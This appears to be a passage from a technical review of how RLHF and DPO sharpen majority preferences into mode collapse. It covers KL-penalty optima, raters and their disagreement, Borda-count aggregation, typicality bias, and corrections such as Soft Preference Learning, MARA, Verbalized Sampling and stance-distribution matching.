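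To test this, the researchers trained Mistral 7B Instruct on human comparisons with β = 0.1 and values of α/β from 1 to 11. They drew 16 replies to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine combinations. On six of them, it also beat DPO combined with sampling rules that discard improbable tokens. Quality still fell as diversity rose, but the text didn't become mostly nonsensical as it did with high ordinary temperatures.

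In one experiment on opinions, each model wrote 32 replies to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online test of political views, and GPT-4o mini rated each reply's agreement with the statement from 1 to 4. Ratings for the same statement varied more with Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 2 than with standard DPO. DPO with a sampling temperature of 1.4 gave about the same spread, but its text was less coherent. The researchers didn't compare the replies with any population's opinions, so they showed that variety increased but not that the proportions were right.

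They also measured the trade-off in mathematics, where variety helps only if the model has many attempts. On hard problems from a school mathematics test, setting α/β to 1.1 raised the share solved within 128 attempts from 49% to 58%. On easy problems, the share solved at the first attempt fell from 34% to 24%.

An α/β ratio of 1.1 would do almost nothing to preserve a minority opinion. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that favours neither side, an 80–20 split would still become 99.9997% to 0.0003%, and a ratio of 2 would make it 99.9% to 0.1%. The result comes close to the population's shares only at the top of the tested range, where a ratio of 11 gives 78–22. Slocum and colleagues found that performance was best at intermediate ratios. They suggest that much of the disagreement in the comparison data may be random error, in which case exaggerating the majority somewhat reduces the noise,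 as a majority vote would.

### A target that is already concentrated

More training would not fix collapse, because the objective itself produces it. As derived above, maximising the objective is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*), so better optimisation brings the model closer to π*, which is itself concentrated. This is the central argument of GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They note that researchers commonly set β as low as 0.001. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the odds under π* are more than 10⁴³ to 1 in favour of the higher-reward answer.

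When two answers have exactly the same reward, training leaves their relative odds where the reference model had them, whatever the value of β. If raters don't care which side of a political question an answer takes, the tuned model keeps the reference model's lean. But at β = 0.01, a reward model that mistakenly scores one answer just 0.05 higher than the other multiplies the odds in its favour by about 148.

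If the rewards differ and the reference model prefers the lower-scoring answer, β determines which answer wins. The two are equally likely when

r(B) − r(A) = β [log π_ref(A) − log π_ref(B)].

If a population prefers one answer by 55 to 45 and the reference model favours the other by 90 to 10, the tuned model gives both answers equally often at β = 0.09. It gives the majority's answer 45% of the time at β = 0.1 and 86% at β = 0.05, so a small change in β can reverse which opinion the model usually expresses.

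Concentration also makes a model harder to adapt. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers rewards that are weighted sums of several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. With a weak KL penalty, the model concentrates on the answers that are best under the weights used in training. For a user with different priorities, it then does worse than a system that generates varied answers and chooses among them using that user's weights. The disadvantage disappears only if the training weights and the user's weights favour the same answers.

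### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence isn't symmetric, and many researchers have blamed collapse on the direction that RLHF uses. RLHF penalises the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), which averages over the new model's answers. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's answers. Textbooks describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking and the forward KL as mass-covering. If a single bell curve has to approximate a distribution with two peaks, minimising the reverse KL places it on one peak, while minimising the forward KL stretches it across both.

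GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast depends on the curve being too simple to fit both peaks. A language model can represent almost any distribution, so both divergences are smallest when the model matches its target exactly. The shape of the target therefore matters more than the direction of the divergence.

The same reasoning explains why SFT and RLHF can lead to very different results. According to *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, SFT minimises a forward KL toward its training data, while penalised reinforcement learning minimises a reverse KL toward π*, the reference model tilted by the reward. The targets matter as well as the directions, because minimising the forward KL toward π* would mean supervised training on samples from π*, which would reproduce the same concentration.

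Developers can also keep the reward and simply swap the penalty, replacing KL(π‖π_ref) with KL(π_ref‖π). GX-Chen and colleagues show that this doesn't minimise a forward KL toward any fixed target. Its optimum is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the earlier populations, with an even reference model, the formula gives these probabilities for the majority's answer:

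| Share preferring A | β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | 88% | 81% |
| 80% | 0.1 | 99.9999% | 96.5% |
| 55% | 0.01 | over 99.9999% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 0.01 | over 99.9999% | 99.6% |

The forward penalty protects the minority to some extent, because the minority's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β rather than exponentially. But at the usual settings, a narrow majority still becomes a very large one. The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* accordingly says in its abstract that both penalties "tend to" concentrate the target under common settings, not that they always do.

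### Rescaling the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues correct the target by changing the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer and picks an anchor z, the good answer that is most likely under the reference model. Rewards below the threshold stay the same. Every good answer y instead gets

r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

The second term is larger for answers that the reference model rarely gives. Substituting the new reward into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so all good answers end up equally likely.

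The researchers asked Qwen2.5 3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both choices equally. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the training runs ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured before training. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often.

The models in this test collapsed further than the theory predicts. The rewards for 1 and 2 were equal, so the optimum should have kept their original odds. The original model favoured 1, so runs that settled on 2 had moved away from the optimum. Something outside the formula must have contributed, possibly random drift during training, which a weak penalty does little to correct.

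A second experiment trained Qwen3 1.7B on user prompts with a learned reward model, then sampled ten replies to each prompt in a test of creative variety. After training with two standard reinforcement learning methods, the model produced an average of 3.96 and 3.88 distinct ideas per prompt, compared with 4.01 before training. With MARA, it produced 4.14 using the reverse KL penalty and 4.62 using the forward one, and a separate reward model also scored its replies higher. The margin of error on each count is about 0.25, so the gain with the reverse penalty could be due to chance. By one measure, MARA's replies were no more varied in meaning than those from the standard methods.

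Giving every good answer equal probability is a sensible aim for creative writing, but it would introduce a different distortion when representing a population's opinions. An opinion held by 5% of people would become as likely as one held by 95%, provided both passed the threshold. The table shows A's probability at the optimum under each correction, for a population that prefers A by 55 to 45, with β = 0.1 for the methods that use it.

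| Method | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 90% | Reference gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 88% | 98.5% | 45% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.2 | 73% | 89% | 48% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| Preference matching, plain version | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| MARA, both answers above threshold | 50% | 50% | 50% |

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead traces the collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, so that rare answers get more weight and the model learns to choose answers in proportion to their rewards. This wouldn't work directly with Bradley–Terry rewards, which can be negative and have meaning only as differences. A developer would first have to convert them into shares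 by taking exponentials.

### Where practice departs from the theory

All of these results treat the raters as one pool. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines what the reward model learns as the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers answer A to answer B. A value of 55% could mean that 55% of raters always prefer A, or that every rater is nearly indifferent and picks A 55% of the time. The reward is the same in both cases, although only in the first are the raters divided.

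Pooling can even raise the probability of the wrong answer. In an example from *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), a small minority strongly prefers answer b, while the large majority strongly prefers answer c and slightly prefers answer a to b. A limit on how far the model may drift from its reference model nearly rules out c. RLHF then gives almost all the probability to b, whereas the best policy within the limit would give it to answer a.

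The two-answer formula also treats each opinion as a single answer, but many different replies can express the same opinion, and their rewards vary with style and quality. Suppose every reply in favour of A has a reward of 0, while half of those in favour of B score 0.5 and half score −0.5. The averages are equal, but at β = 0.1 B gets 98.7% of the probability, because optimisation strongly favours the replies that score 0.5. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues more generally that stronger optimisation increases any trait that is over-represented among high-scoring replies, and shows that the same happens when a developer generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. A political lean could therefore grow without any rater preferring it, if replies with that lean also tended to be better written.

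Real reward models are inexact and can overstate or understate the gap between two answers. Xiao and colleagues note that reward models often overfit the comparisons they learn from, which can exaggerate the gap. They add that β may then correct for the scale of the rewards, since only the ratio r/β affects the optimum. The exponent of 10 at β = 0.1 holds only if the rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, and halving all the rewards before training would reduce it to 5.

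Some developers train without a KL penalty, in which case the formula for π* doesn't apply. The optimum then puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if only 51% of people prefer it. According to the RLHF Book lecture, however, reinforcement learning still tends to find solutions close to its starting point, because the model learns from its own samples.

That tendency and limited training may explain why measured changes are often much smaller than the formula suggests, as they were after SFT in the Tülu models that Ziaei tested. If training is short and its comparisons seldom concern politics, a model's opinions could stay close to where SFT put them, however concentrated the optimum is.

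## What raters and comparison data contribute

The formulas in the previous section assume that comparisons come from a representative sample of the public and that people's choices show what they prefer. Real comparisons come mostly from paid workers selected and instructed by a company. Their choices also depend on style, familiarity and chance, and training enlarges whatever majority those choices produce.

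### Who the raters are

Companies publish little about their raters, and the best-known figures date from 2022. According to Casper and colleagues, about half of OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were between 25 and 34 years old. Anthropic's raters were 68% white, from an initial pool that was 82% white, though they seemed closer to the general population in other ways, such as sex. OpenAI also chose raters for their agreement with its own researchers. This might help explain why its tuned models moved toward the views of liberal and educated Americans in Santurkar and colleagues' survey, but Casper and colleagues consider the exact cause unclear.

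An unrepresentative pool of raters skews a model's opinions, and pooling the raters' preferences makes those opinions sharper. Suppose 52% of the public prefer answer A to answer B, but only 48% of the raters do. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, the optimum of standard RLHF gives A a probability of 31%. A representative pool would have given it 69%, so the makeup of the pool decides which answer is more likely. Neither pool produces a 52–48 model, because the reward reflects only a pooled preference, which the exponent 1/β then enlarges. Recruiting a more representative sample can therefore correct the skew but not the sharpness.

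Instructions also shape the data. If a company tells raters to prefer balanced answers about abortion, their choices could be nearly unanimous however much they disagree about the issue. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) compare RLHF with survey research, drawing on OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017. A pollster defines a population, samples it and asks people what they think. In RLHF, the company tells raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filters out or merges their disagreements. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that RLHF falls short of survey standards in how it defines the population, combines answers and ensures that it measures what it is meant to measure. They also argue that RLHF is a form of content moderation, because it determines which outputs a model may produce.

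*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, whose 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India followed their own opinions instead of an external rubric. But raters can't choose a view that none of the candidate answers expresses. The same project compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied much less than the people's.

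Outsiders can rarely check any of this for a particular model. Lambert notes that no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

### How much preferences differ

Most comparison datasets don't show whether a dissenting choice came from a different kind of person. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) created PRISM, the source of the contested prompts in the Olmo 3 study, to record this. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes how 1,500 people from 75 countries answered questions about themselves and what they wanted from language models, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies. Participants differed in what they chose to discuss and which models they preferred, so a different group of raters could have produced a different ranking.

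In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts, so differences in their scores partly reflect differences in what they asked. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by drawing every rater's material from the same set of 1,761 prompts and replies about gender. Its 1,095 raters in the United States and Germany scored replies on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Each reply had about three raters, who disagreed 85% of the time, counting even one-point differences.

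Some of the differences were associated with raters' gender, politics or race. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than differences in points on the rating scale.

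Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. The model trained on liberals' ratings improved by 5.0 percentage points more in emotional awareness than the one trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap in emotional awareness was 4.7 points between the models trained on white and Black raters' ratings, and the gap in toxicity was 3.4 points between those trained on women's and men's ratings. Changing only the raters therefore changed the models' behaviour slightly.

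People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's α, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the groups, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company that gave every group its proper weight would still be pooling people who disagree, and would have to represent their disagreements in the training data, usually as a single score for each answer.

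### One ranking from two groups

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the reward model can't observe, standard reward learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

The result follows from how the Bradley–Terry model fits its data. Let p(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer answer a to answer b, and suppose that raters compare every pair equally often. The best-fitting rewards r then satisfy, for every answer a,

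Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b),

where both sums run over the other answers b. The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the answers with the most actual wins must have the highest rewards. The right side is the Borda count. It doesn't depend on who supplied the wins.

Suppose raters compare three answers to a question about taxes. Of these raters, 55% rank the answers cut, keep, raise, and the other 45% rank them in the opposite order. The table gives the resulting rewards and the optimum at β = 0.1 with a reference model that gives each answer equal probability.

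| Answer | First choice of | Average share of comparisons won | Reward | Probability after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut taxes | 55% | 55% | 0.13 | 75% |
| Keep taxes as they are | 0% | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| Raise taxes | 45% | 45% | −0.13 | 5% |

The reward model has learned the larger group's ranking, so although 45% of people rank "Raise taxes" first, it ends up less likely than an answer that is nobody's first choice.

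The larger group's favorite answer doesn't always win. Suppose the 45% instead rank the answers keep, raise, cut. "Cut" still beats each of the others by 55 to 45. But everyone now prefers "keep" to "raise", so "keep" wins 72.5% of its comparisons on average, while "cut" wins 55%. The reward for "keep" is 0.53 higher than for "cut", and RLHF gives "keep" a probability of 99.5%, although most people prefer "cut". If raters had compared only "keep" and "cut", "cut" would have ended up with 88%. The winner can therefore depend on which other answers the model generated for comparison.

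Comparisons also don't record how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. Casper and colleagues imagine one type of answer that is always worth 1 to a rater and another that is worth 10, but the rater overlooks the second type's value 60% of the time and scores it 0. The first type wins most comparisons, although the second has an average score of 4.

Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. *Distortion of AI Alignment* showed that RLHF's shortfall in average user satisfaction can grow exponentially with a parameter of the Bradley–Terry model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses a version of RLHF that clips the rewards, and its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Both papers judge a model by average satisfaction, but a model could do well on that measure while almost never expressing the view of the 45%.

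### The preference for familiar text

Pooling can't explain why a model would become sharper on questions where raters have no preference. When two answers have equal rewards, RLHF should leave their relative odds unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that rewards are rarely equal because people prefer text that feels familiar. They cite psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

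They call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, ε is noise, and a base model's log-probability for the answer stands for how typical it is. The weight α measures the bias and would be zero if raters didn't care about familiarity.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5.

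The effect on training follows from the optimum that the previous section derived. Substituting the biased reward gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

If two answers are equally useful, the last factor cancels, and their odds under the reference model are raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, that power is 6.7, which turns a 60–40 lean into 94–6. Pooling favours answers that win many comparisons, whereas familiarity breaks ties in favour of whichever answer was already more likely under the reference model, even if no rater has a view on the matter.

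However, that calculation only suits very short answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For 100-token answers, the same estimate implies a power of only about 1.06 at β = 0.1. The power would return to 6.7 if β were 0.001, a value some researchers use.

Matching answers for correctness also leaves other differences between them. A clear answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one, so part of the estimated bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity. Bias in comparison data also can't directly explain the narrowing that Ziaei measured in the Tülu models, because most of it happened before any training on comparisons. Typicality bias plausibly contributes to sharpness, but the evidence doesn't establish it as the main cause.

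Zhang and colleagues also propose Verbalized Sampling, a remedy that requires no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, but that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is varied. In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Human evaluation scores rose by 26%. More capable models benefited more from the method.

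In another test, the model was asked to name a US state, and it kept answering California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the states instead, their average over ten trials was close to each state's frequency in a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

Asking a model for probabilities may add little to asking it for many answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that asked for every possible answer, with and without probabilities. Its measure, diversity coverage, is the total quality score of all the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total for that number of answers. The table gives diversity coverage after 50 answers, as a percentage. The simple questions have a fixed set of correct answers, such as the days of the week. The last row uses Verbalized Sampling's original prompt.

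| Prompt | Simple, Llama 8B | Simple, GPT-4o | Open-ended, Llama 8B | Open-ended, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 88.6 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| List all, with probabilities | 89.8 | 84.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| System prompt, list all | 72.0 | 68.1 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| System prompt, with probabilities | 79.2 | 68.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

With the original prompt, adding probabilities made no difference or helped slightly. Simply asking for all the answers, with no system prompt, did better still on both kinds of question, so much of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling may come from requesting several answers in one reply. However, Liu and colleagues found that quality fell as the list went on.

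Covering a range of answers is also a different goal from matching how common each answer is in a population. A list can include one answer held by 90% of people and another held by 2% without showing which is which. The probabilities could show this if they were accurate, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether they were.

### Disagreement or error

Slocum and colleagues' argument for some sharpening depends on how much of the disagreement in comparison data is random error. The usual evidence concerns HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a 63% agreement rate among Anthropic's annotators. That figure appears to come from comparing the annotators with Anthropic's own researchers. If so, it partly measures disagreement between the annotators and the company.

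A 63% agreement rate between two ordinary raters can reflect mistakes or real differences in preference. If one answer is always better and each rater independently picks it 75.5% of the time, two raters will agree 63% of the time. They will agree just as often if nobody makes mistakes but 75.5% of people prefer one answer and 24.5% the other. In both cases, RLHF with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two answers equal probability will produce the leading answer more than 99.99% of the time. This corrects the raters' mistakes in the first case but nearly eliminates the opinion of a quarter of the population in the second.

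Some evidence points to errors in HH-RLHF's labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed a share of the labels in several datasets and trained reward models on them. The models trained on HH-RLHF lost confidence faster than most, which suggests that its labels were noisier to begin with. HH-RLHF also contains many more pairs of similar answers, and raters may choose between near-identical answers almost at random.

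Other disagreement is too systematic to be random error. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that raters' demographics predicted much of the disagreement in DICES, a dataset of safety ratings. The paper's own experts disagreed because they applied different professional frameworks, so replacing crowdworkers with specialists wouldn't necessarily produce agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons based mainly on real users' requests.

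*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes that developers remove disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, which is noise, and keep disagreement that arises when a task makes people draw on their own beliefs and experiences, which is informative. How to treat disagreement also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who provide evidence about some question, and raters who have authority to decide it. A rater who departs from the designers' view has made a mistake under the first model, but overruling that rater needs a justification under the third.

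Ali and colleagues found that training on every individual rating, which preserves disagreement among raters, reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating for each reply. However, keeping every rating also provides more training examples, which may explain part of the difference. The team generated all test answers at temperature 0, so the result doesn't show whether the model expressed a wider range of views.

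All of these proposals assume that raters have preferences to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption, drawing on decades of survey research. Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later psychologists showed that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters can have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they expect problems with judgements about harm, neutrality or controversial advice.

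Some raters in PRISM scored the same or similar material more than once. In 20% of these pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. In 44 of the pairs that differed this much, the prompt, reply and model were identical. One person scored a model's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as reflecting no real preference and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

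They also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request in more technical language.

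Averaging would remove these errors if they were random, but the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whatever the wording, which could produce part of this gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

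Sharpening removes noise only if errors fall evenly on both sides of the right answer. If a question's wording moves uncertain raters from an even split to 55–45, RLHF amplifies that accidental lead just as it would a real majority. The result looks as if a minority view has been suppressed, although there may have been no settled majority or minority.

One response is to model each rater's reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes a common version, which gives every rater a parameter for how closely their choices follow the shared reward. But someone who consistently holds a minority view also departs from the shared reward, so this model can give a dissenter the same low reliability score as a careless rater. Asking each rater the same question again would help separate the two, since a dissenter should repeat the choice and a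 careless rater often won't. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used preference datasets rarely include such repeated ratings.

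## What a tuned model can still express when asked

A tuned model that gives one answer nearly every time may still be able to give others. For example, an assistant might suggest a recipe with meat by default but a vegan one to a user who is vegan. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) calls the narrowing of unprompted answers "default collapse" and a model's ability to take up a view specified in the prompt "in-context steerability". A narrow default does limited harm if users can override it. If tuning also weakens steerability, people who disagree with the default may not get their own view expressed even when they ask for it.

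### Training a model toward one side

Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of a disagreement and tracked what happened to the other side. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers, at opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions, such as collectivism versus individualism or accepting uncertainty versus seeking structure.

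The researchers trained a separate copy of each model toward each end of each dimension. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They kept all the questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the rest, and took three measurements on these held-out questions as training went on:

- The default is the share of questions on which the model prefers the trained side's answer when the prompt mentions no viewpoint.
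- Steerability is the share on which it follows an explicit instruction to answer by a stated principle. A question counts only if the model follows both sides' principles.
- Recognition is the share on which it can say which answer fits a stated principle, when told that its own preference doesn't matter. Again, it must be right for both sides.

The steering and recognition prompts give the model the same principle, question and answers, and differ mainly in the task. If a model recognises the matching answer but doesn't give it when instructed to, the researchers call this a "won't" failure. If it fails at both tasks, they call this a "can't" failure.

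The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 over its twelve SFT runs. The last two rows give a judge model's ratings of free-text answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the trained or requested side.

| | Before training | After SFT toward one side | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
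| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Free text, default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text, told which side to take | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

After SFT, the model chose the trained side's answer on virtually every question, even when told to do the opposite. It did the same on questions about work and family, topics it had never seen in training, so it had learned to favour a value and not just particular answers. Most steering failures were also recognition failures, which would mean the model was unable to follow the instruction in those cases.

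However, the recognition test can't distinguish a model that doesn't know which answer fits from one that has learned to pick the trained side whenever it sees two options. The free-text answers suggest that the model kept much of this knowledge. When it was told to argue for the opposing side in its own words, its score fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 at the end, but its answers still leaned toward the side it had been told to take.

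The researchers also gave the collapsed models recognition training, which taught them only to identify which answer matched which principle, with no examples of following either. After a small number of updates, steerability rose from about 1% to more than 90%, while the default mostly stayed on the trained side. Such a quick recovery would be surprising if the earlier training had erased the opposing view. However, the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the models may have partly relearned to use the stated principle. The researchers therefore don't claim that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability.

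### Weaker signals and real survey questions

The DPO runs give the clearest evidence that a model's default answers can narrow without the model losing the ability to express other views. Default answers lost almost all their diversity at every β from 2 down to 0.05. (The paper uses β for the inverse, so its values are converted here.) But steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. A developer who checked only the default answers would have seen little difference between these models.

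RLHF gave less consistent results. The share of default answers on the trained side rose as the penalty weakened, from 52% at β = 0.2 to 69% at β = 0.05 and 92% at β = 0.001. In multiple choice, steerability fell faster with a weaker penalty. In free text it fell at every setting, and it ended lower at β = 0.1 (4.31) than at β = 0.001 (5.38). About a third of the free-text answers were malformed at both settings, so some of the loss may be general damage to the model. The penalty in these runs applied only to the relative odds of the two listed answers and did little to stop the rest of the model's behaviour from drifting.

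Dierking and colleagues also made the RLHF signal less one-sided by reversing the preferred answer on some training questions. With a quarter of the questions reversed, the default at β = 0.001 still reached 93%, because the reward model had learned the majority's general preference and applied it to almost every question, including the reversed ones. With 45% reversed, the default reached 70%. The reward gaps between the two sides were about 0.01 or less, whereas a reward model that fitted a 55–45 split exactly would have a gap of 0.20. Real reward models can therefore understate a narrow majority, which makes the sharpening weaker than the formula for the RLHF optimum predicts.

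The researchers repeated the SFT experiment on Pew survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. Llama 3.1 already gave the liberal majority's answer 82% of the time before this training. Averaged over runs toward each group, the share of default answers on the trained side rose to 93%. Steerability fell from 46% to 31% but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so the two abilities don't always decline together. The model could also often follow a group's view on questions where it had failed the recognition test. Recognition training again improved both abilities, raising recognition to 64% and steerability to 66%.

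These experiments used a deliberately one-sided training signal. In the main SFT runs, every example favoured the same side of the same value, and the model trained on each example three times. An ordinary pipeline mixes many aims and seldom trains so heavily on any one of them. The results show what such one-sided training can do, but they don't show how much steerability a commercial assistant has lost. The work on Spectrum Tuning, a method described in the next section, provides better evidence on ordinary pipelines. It found released assistants less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks.

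### Rewarding a mix of stances

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep optimising a reward without letting it decide how often each view appears. The developer specifies a target q, the share of replies that should express each stance, and adds a penalty for departing from it. Let p be the shares that the model actually produces and γ the weight of the new penalty. The objective is to maximise

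E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − γ KL(p‖q).

The first two terms are the ordinary RLHF objective, which, as derived earlier, equals a constant minus β KL(π‖π*), where π* is the usual optimum. That divergence has two parts, one for how often each stance appears and one for which replies the model uses to express it. The new penalty depends only on the first part, so the best solution leaves the second as it was. Within each stance, the replies keep the relative probabilities that RLHF would have given them. The share of each stance s becomes proportional to

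p*(s)^(β/(β+γ)) × q(s)^(γ/(β+γ)),

where p* gives the stance shares under ordinary RLHF. This is a weighted geometric average of the RLHF result and the target.

The earlier population prefers A by 55 to 45. With an even reference model, β = 0.1 and equal rewards for all replies on the same side, ordinary RLHF gives A an 88% share. With a 55–45 target, A's share is 75% at γ = 0.1 and 59% at γ = 1. If β then falls to 0.001, A's share rises to nearly 100% under ordinary RLHF, but only to 60% with the target at γ = 1. As long as γ stays fixed, the minority view survives however weak the ordinary penalty becomes. It can still become rare if γ is small or if the best replies on the majority side score much higher.

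The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses two judge models. One identifies prompts that touch on the chosen value, and the other rates each reply on a seven-point stance scale. Each reply's bonus is the natural logarithm of its stance's target share minus the natural logarithm of that stance's recent share. If the target for a stance is 25%, the bonus is 0.92 when 10% of recent replies took that stance and −0.47 when 40% did.

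The researchers tested this in two runs, each rewarding one side of one value and setting a target for another. In the first, the probability of the rewarded side, competitive achievement, rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence between the model's stances on hierarchy and their target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the probability of the rewarded side, indulgence, rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence for individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Most of this drop came from the model giving fewer neutral answers, which the target didn't allow. The two values also overlapped, so the reward partly worked against the target.

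This is an early result. The researchers made up the targets rather than taking them from a population, and they used the same judge model for training and evaluation. They compared each trained model with its starting point, but not with a model trained on the same reward without the new penalty. The practical version of the method also pools stances across all the relevant prompts. A model could therefore meet a 50–50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, so it would still give only one view on any single question, however often it was asked. The researchers haven't tested whether the method preserves steerability.

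### Describing a group and answering as its members

The tests so far elicited one view at a time. Representing a group's views is harder because its members disagree, and a model may be able to state how they divide without being able to reproduce the division. Meister and colleagues demonstrated this with a biased coin. They told models the probability of heads and asked for a flip. The models' probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the stated ones. The same models came much closer when they wrote out thirty flips or stated the percentages.

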